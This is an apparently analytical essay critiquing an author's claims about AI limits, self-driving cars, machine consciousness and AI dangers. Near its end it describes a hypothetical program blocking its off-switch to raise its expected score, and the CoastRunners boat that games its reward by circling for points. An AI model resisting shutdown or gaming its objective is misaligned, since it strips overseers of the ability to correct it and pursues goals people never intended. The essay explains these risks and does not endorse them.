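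Better arguments against automated judges would apply even if machines never made logical mistakes. Statutes contain many words, such as "angemessen" (reasonable), that nobody has defined precisely. Language models can work with such words because they learn from how people use them, but they cannot take responsibility for an interpretation. The German constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, and the European Union's AI Act treats software that helps courts interpret facts and law as high-risk. People who lose a case also have an interest in knowing that someone has heard them and can be held to account.

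Otte thinks that humans escape the limit. According to the teaser for his 2020 interview on the podcast *Selbstbewusste KI* ("Self-aware AI"), he holds that no algorithm can describe the mind. His reason, given in Physik Journal, is that learning changes the physical structure of people's brains, whereas in a computer it changes only the contents of the registers (small memory cells) and leaves the hardware as it was. He concludes that software must obey the laws of mathematics but biological intelligence need not, and that the limits of mathematics are the ultimate limits of every AI. He expects AI to surpass people at algorithmic tasks in less complex systems, but never at highly complex problems that refer back to themselves.

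The argument does not show that brains escape Gödel's limit. The contents of a register are physical too, since they consist of electrical charges or voltages, and a change in physical structure may still follow rules that a computer can calculate. Otte's own gearbox is made of metal, yet a simple formula predicts its output speed. He would need evidence that brains do something no computer could calculate even in principle, and the fact that their connections change is not such evidence.

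The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have defended a more direct version of the idea. For any consistent system of rules, they argue, a mathematician can see that a certain statement is true although the system cannot prove it, so the mathematician must be more than a system of rules. Critics answer that the mathematician can see this only by already knowing that the system is free of contradictions. Nobody knows this for certain about complicated systems, and people have good reason to doubt that their own beliefs are consistent. The dispute continues, but even if Penrose were right, it would not support Otte's argument about cars, because people can drive without deciding undecidable statements.

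### Self-driving cars

Otte's forecast about cars has become firmer. In *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz* he wrote that he did not believe robot cars would drive fully autonomously on "our roads" in the coming decades, and he called this a prime example of a personal opinion. Two years later, with the ten reasons he added to the textbook's second edition, he changed "the coming decades" to "never". In 2025 he wrote in *Physik Journal* that "worldwide" autonomous driving would never become reality, and that even in 50 years no robot would fetch people a coffee at home. In 2026 he moved the claim about cars to the textbook's summary page, where he presented it as a consequence of logic and left out the remark about personal opinion.

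During the same years, driverless taxis became an everyday service in several American cities. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles (over 430 million kilometres) up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The company made this comparison itself, so the exact figure calls for some caution, but its cars would be no safer than people only if it had overestimated the human crash rate more than fivefold.

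Waymo's record also includes failures. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its taxis running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

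The freeway incidents fit one of the practical hurdles in Otte's Jena slides, namely that learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training. Most people would understand at once what a row of police cars across the road means. In the same slides he points out that a person needs at most 1,000 kilometres of practice to drive independently, whereas an AI needs over a million and still cannot do it. The comparison leaves out the some 17 years a person has spent learning to see, move and guess what other people will do before the first driving lesson. It also leaves out that a company has to train its software only once and can then copy it into every car. Needing more practice makes the software more expensive to train, but it does not limit how well the software can eventually drive.

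Whether Waymo has refuted Otte depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Engineers usually distinguish five levels of automation, which the lay book shows in a figure. A level 4 car drives without human help, but only in certain areas or conditions, while a level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a competent person could. Waymo's taxis are at level 4. They drive only in areas that the company has mapped and the authorities have approved, and staff in a control centre can advise a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. No company offers a level 5 car, so if Otte means driving everywhere, as the word "worldwide" suggests, his forecast has not failed yet.

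His argument from logic is weaker, because it would apply to level 4 as much as to level 5. The areas approved for level 4 cars are full of cyclists, children, delivery vans and drunk pedestrians. If driving among people required solving problems that no algorithm can solve, the cars would have trouble in the middle of San Francisco as well as on unmapped mountain roads. Waymo's millions of rides are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI is unsuited to driving in principle, though they don't show when, or whether, a car will be able to drive everywhere.

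Germany has adopted the narrower meaning in law. Since July 2021, less than five months after the lay book appeared, the road traffic act has allowed cars without a driver in defined operating areas, provided that a person supervises them from a distance and can switch them off. But in 2025, a safety driver was still on board when passengers travelled in the trials in the Rhine-Main region around Frankfurt and in Hamburg, where the Volkswagen subsidiary MOIA was testing electric minibuses. Otte's 2021 opinion about "our roads" therefore still held in Germany after its first few years, though he had meant it to hold for decades.

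## What do the books say about conscious machines and the dangers of AI?

Otte also has reasons other than logic for saying that computers will never drive fully autonomously. In his essay for the magazine issue by Zweig and colleagues, he adds that self-driving cars only simulate seeing. In his 2020 interview with Wendland and colleagues, he recalls telling a large carmaker that its cars drive "komplett blind" (completely blind). By seeing, he means having an inner experience of shapes and colours.

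Driving does not seem to require such an experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view and yet point correctly to objects there, a condition neurologists call blindsight. Driverless taxis also use ordinary digital computers to steer around pedestrians, whether or not those computers experience anything. Otte argues at greater length about the separate question of whether a machine could have experiences at all.

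### The glass of water

Otte defines strong AI as requiring consciousness. In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, he explains that consciousness matters so much to him because he believes there can be no perception, feelings or will without it.

In both the 2019 and 2026 versions of the textbook's opening chapter, Otte denies that consciousness will somehow appear once AI is complicated enough, as many researchers hope because it somehow did in the brain. He writes that nobody can create life by stirring organic molecules into a glass of water. This is a good reply to people who think any kind of complexity is enough, but a poor one to those who think a particular organisation is enough, because a bacterium differs from a soup of the same molecules mainly in how its parts are arranged and what they do to one another.

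In the essay for Zweig and colleagues, Otte also writes that earthworms are not especially clever but have consciousness, whereas ChatGPT is highly intelligent and has none. He therefore treats intelligence and consciousness as independent and draws them as two axes at right angles. They may well be independent, but Otte assumes what his example should show, since nobody can measure experience in a worm or a chatbot. He also finds it plausible that every living thing, even a plant, has some form of consciousness, but many biologists would disagree.

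His next example is a person listening to music. A researcher who opened the skull and examined the hearing centre neuron by neuron would find only electrical signals and no sound, yet the person hears notes. Otte concludes that brain and consciousness are both natural but have fundamentally different "substrates". The example does show that measuring signals reveals little about experience. But this applies to computers as well as brains, so finding only electrical signals in a computer's transistors is no evidence that the computer hears nothing.

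### Does the material matter?

Otte's best-known comparison is with simulations. A computer simulating an earthquake doesn't shake anything, and one simulating water doesn't make anything wet. He concludes that a computer simulating sight doesn't see anything either. The philosopher John Searle used a simulated rainstorm to make the same point in 1980.

Functionalists disagree with Searle and Otte. They define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, so they hold that the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. They argue that some simulations are the real thing, since a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. The earthquake example therefore does not settle whether experience is more like water, which a computer can only simulate, or more like addition, which it can actually do.

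David Chalmers gave functionalists a further argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and at the end he still says that he hears music. If silicon cannot support experience, the music must have faded or stopped without his noticing or mentioning it, which Chalmers finds very implausible. Otte could reply that no digital chip can copy everything a neuron does, but he would need evidence for that. The argument also doesn't support the view that chatbots are conscious, because their organisation is quite unlike a brain's.

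Researchers have tried to make the question testable. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. One is a workspace with limited capacity whose contents are available to all other parts of the system. They looked for these properties in the design of AI systems rather than in what the systems say, because a chatbot trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether it has any or not. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. They presented the approach again in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025.

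They agree with Otte about the systems of 2023. But they adopted functionalism as a working assumption, and someone who rejects it has little reason to accept the indicators. The method therefore cannot refute Otte, but it does show that his claim that no software will ever be conscious is a philosophical position, which beginners should not mistake for a finding of computer science.

### Energies that nobody can measure

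Otte thinks other hardware could produce consciousness where software fails. He calls the idea a hypothesis in both "Dummies" books. In the contents list of *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*, he writes that producing consciousness "probably" requires quantum physics. The corresponding heading in the third edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* no longer contains "probably".

Otte explains the idea most clearly in his magazine essay. Nobody has ever measured a state of consciousness, so such states might not exist, or they might have an energy that instruments cannot register. He chooses the second and suggests that their energy is an imaginary number, a multiple of the square root of −1. He notes that physicists already work with imaginary energies.

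They do, but those energies have measurable effects. In quantum physics, a state with energy *E* changes over time by the factor

e^(−i*E*t/ħ)

where t is time and ħ is a constant of nature. If *E* is an ordinary number, the size of this factor stays at 1 and the state lasts. If *E* has an imaginary part of −Γ/2, the probability of still finding the state shrinks as e^(−Γt/ħ). Physicists describe unstable particles in this way and determine Γ from how quickly they decay. An imaginary energy is thus no reason for a state to escape measurement.

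Quantum theories of the mind face another physical objection. Delicate quantum states last only while they are not disturbed by their surroundings, and the brain is warm, wet and crowded. Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000) that such states would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, at least ten billion times shorter than the 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds on which neurons work. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński answered in 2002 with corrected figures of up to 10⁻⁴ seconds for structures inside the neurons. This was still too short, and they needed additional mechanisms to extend it.

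Otte names the physicist Roger Penrose, whose theory Tegmark was criticising, as one of his forerunners. But in the interview by Wendland and colleagues, he avoids the term quantum entanglement because physicists would object that entangled states need special preparation. He speaks instead of "coincidence" between the brain's "non-energetic" wave functions and the objects outside. He also uses this idea to explain why people see a thing in front of them and not inside their heads. Tegmark's figures may not apply to such states, but established quantum physics does not support the idea of such states. Mirrors are a simpler problem for the theory. A person looking into one sees a face behind the glass, where there is only a wall, so the brain must work out an object's position without any direct connection to it.

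Otte also told Wendland that he came to the subject around 2006, when the owner of the Swiss company he worked for asked whether thoughts could influence matter. Otte's team rebuilt an experiment from Princeton in which volunteers try to make a random number generator produce more ones or more zeros. They tested several hundred people and offered money for success. Otte says that the result was not statistically significant, but that individual volunteers succeeded. With that many volunteers, some would be expected to succeed by luck. If 300 people try and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about 15 will pass.

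To his credit, Otte wants experiments to settle the question. In the essay he predicts that imaginary states will carry correlations between quantum computers any distance apart. Standard physics rules out such correlations if the machines have never interacted or shared a common influence, so a clear positive result would be a major discovery. He reports no such result.

Integrated information theory, which is less exotic, leads to nearly the same conclusion about hardware. According to this theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Otte called it completely wrong when Wendland asked him about it. But Christof Koch, another guest on the podcast who defends the theory, likewise argues that software on a conventional computer will never be conscious and that brain-like hardware might be. Otte himself said in the interview that the elementary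 mental processes in transistors do not add up to consciousness because nothing integrates them.

The machines Otte has in mind are neuromorphic computers, which build neurons and their connections into the hardware. He told Wendland that digital versions were unsuitable and that only analogue ones, in which the strength of a connection is a continuously varying physical quantity, could make use of quantum effects. In his essay three years later, he gave BrainScaleS in Heidelberg and Intel's Loihi as examples of suitable systems. BrainScaleS has analogue neurons, but Loihi is digital.

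### From "one distant day" to "the next few years"

Otte's forecasts have moved closer, though not in a straight line:

| Source | When a machine might have some consciousness |
|---|---|
| Textbook, first edition, 2019 (*Einführung in die Thematik*) | "one distant day", but not with today's computers |
| Lay book, March 2021 (*Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*) | "one distant day", with neural quantum computers |
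| *Maschinenbewusstsein*, September 2021 (Otte) | "almost" inevitable on neuromorphic computers, perhaps in the coming years |
| Magazine essay, October 2023 (Zweig and colleagues) | in the next few years, in a primitive form |
| Textbook, third edition, 2026 (*Einführung in die Thematik*) | possibly in the next few years, but not with classical computers |

Otte gave two different forecasts of machine consciousness within six months in 2021, so the change is not simply a response to new research. His writing for laypeople described it as distant, while Campus Verlag, the publisher of *Maschinenbewusstsein*, announced that rudimentary consciousness would soon arise in certain machines and called this both fascinating and frightening.

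The forecast of 2026 seems to clash with the summary page of the same edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies*, where Otte writes that strong AI "ist und bleibt Science-Fiction" (is and will remain science fiction). *Maschinenbewusstsein* offers a way to reconcile them. There Otte counts a machine that perceives consciously as weak AI unless it also has self-awareness, feelings and a will of its own. He expects those to take well over a hundred years, if they come at all. By this definition, strong AI could remain science fiction even if a machine perceived something consciously in 2030.

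Readers of the textbook cannot easily work this out, because Otte introduces strong AI there as AI that has consciousness. The edition also contains a smaller contradiction. On the summary page he writes that it is "not (yet)" possible to build machines with demonstrable consciousness, but in the first chapter he writes that today's technology may be enough for conscious prototypes. The word "demonstrable" could explain the difference, since someone might build such a machine without being able to prove that it is conscious. But the chapter also keeps the sentence from 2019 that there is not even a theory of how to produce strong AI, although the summary page mentions rudimentary theories of how to produce consciousness. Otte seems to have updated some passages and overlooked others.

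### Machines with living cells

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte considers the risks of conscious machines made of metal and silicon manageable. He is far more worried about combining machines with human cells, especially brain cells, a practice he calls transhumanism. He writes that this could become the greatest harm AI researchers ever do to society.

Otte gives his reasons in the essay for Zweig and colleagues. A living thing can die, so it has to judge whether what it perceives is good or bad for it. In higher animals these judgements are feelings, and a creature with feelings needs a will to get from bad states to good ones. Nothing is good or bad for a robot in this way, since engineers can add or remove an arm without the robot losing anything that belongs to it. But an AI built from nerve cells might suffer without anyone knowing. If it were in pain, it would do everything to escape,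 and nobody knows how far it would go.

Otte mentions brain cells in a dish that learned to play the video game Pong, and monkeys that played it through brain implants from the company Neuralink. The monkeys are a poor example of an AI with a will, because the will belongs to the monkey and the implant only reads its brain signals. The cells in the dish are a better example of what worries him. They are far simpler than an animal's brain, but larger tissues could raise a serious question about suffering. Otte makes an exception for special medical uses.

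### The owners of AI

In *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz*, Otte tells readers to fear the owners of AI for now, not AI itself. The first danger he lists, however, comes from ordinary users. Because AI is easy to operate, more and more laypeople use it without suspecting how badly it can go wrong. He expects false results on a massive scale, which he calls "fake science", and expects them to harm people. He also lists surveillance and social media as dangers.

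In the interview with Wendland and colleagues, Otte objected to face recognition, credit checks and software meant to detect crimes before they happen. He said AI can be a scalpel or a knife, so the public should decide where companies and authorities may use it. He would never let an algorithm decide whether someone goes to prison or gets an operation. In his magazine essay, he describes the larger danger as an inhuman machine bureaucracy, in which officials justify obeying a system by pointing to its high intelligence. This could happen without a conscious machine if an authority stopped listening to objections.

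He also accuses manufacturers of encouraging the belief that AI could develop a will, because they could then blame the machine when something goes wrong. He cites a 2017 European Parliament report that raised the idea of an "electronic personality" for robots. The report shows that the idea was under discussion, but not that manufacturers have this motive. The European Union did not adopt the idea. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI, and lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer.

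In 2021 Otte called for binding worldwide laws on AI, arguing that guidelines were no longer enough. He compared AI with nuclear power, which people had to both use peacefully and tame. There is still no such worldwide law, but the EU has gone a long way towards one within its own borders. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring, as well as predicting crime solely from a person's profile, and has strictly limited police use of live face recognition in public places. Stricter duties for high-risk systems were to follow from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them.

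Otte wanted no exceptions to the rule that AI must not interfere with people's basic rights on its own, but the Act permits many high-risk systems under human supervision. He also regretted that the draft covered only software. The final text defines AI as a "machine-based system", which could include the neuromorphic hardware he was thinking of.

### Danger without consciousness

When Otte reassures readers about strong AI, he mostly argues that machines have no will. In the 2026 version of his opening chapter, he dismisses the fear of computers that dislike people and therefore want to destroy them. But a machine can be dangerous without wanting to do harm, just as a nuclear reactor can.

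Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook that Otte recommends, describes a different danger in *Human Compatible* (2019). People give a machine a goal and almost always leave out something they care about. The more capable the machine is, the more thoroughly it pursues the incomplete goal at the expense of everything else. Russell stresses that this danger comes from the machine's competence, whether or not it is conscious.

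A program can resist being switched off simply because doing so raises its expected score. Suppose it earns 10 points for completing a task, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it can block the switch but loses 1 point by doing so, its expected score is 9. A program that chooses the higher score will block the switch even if it has no fear of death. Russell therefore proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are doing something wrong.

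Otte partly anticipates this. In the essay for Zweig and colleagues, he grants that programmers could give a present-day system a simulated will in the form of goals. He writes that the programmers would then be responsible for those goals, because no present AI will develop such a will by itself.

A well-known experiment shows why this is not very reassuring. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, yet it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

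The program steering the boat raised its score in a way that people had neither intended nor foreseen, and nothing in its behaviour required consciousness or a will of its own. A boat in a video game harms nobody, however, and Otte could rightly answer that people had chosen the score as the goal.

Otte's advice to "fear the owners" is still sound if it is read as advice about where to apply pressure. He is right that a machine's hatred of humanity belongs in films, and stories about it distract from companies and authorities that already use AI against people's interests. A program with a bad goal can also do little until somebody gives it access to bank accounts, power stations or weapons. The owners make that decision, and laws can hold them to account.

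Even an owner with good intentions can train a model that pursues something else, so the danger doesn't come only from owners who mean harm. Laws therefore have to require tests of the model as well as good conduct from the company. The EU's AI Act does some of this by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 lists loss of control among these risks.
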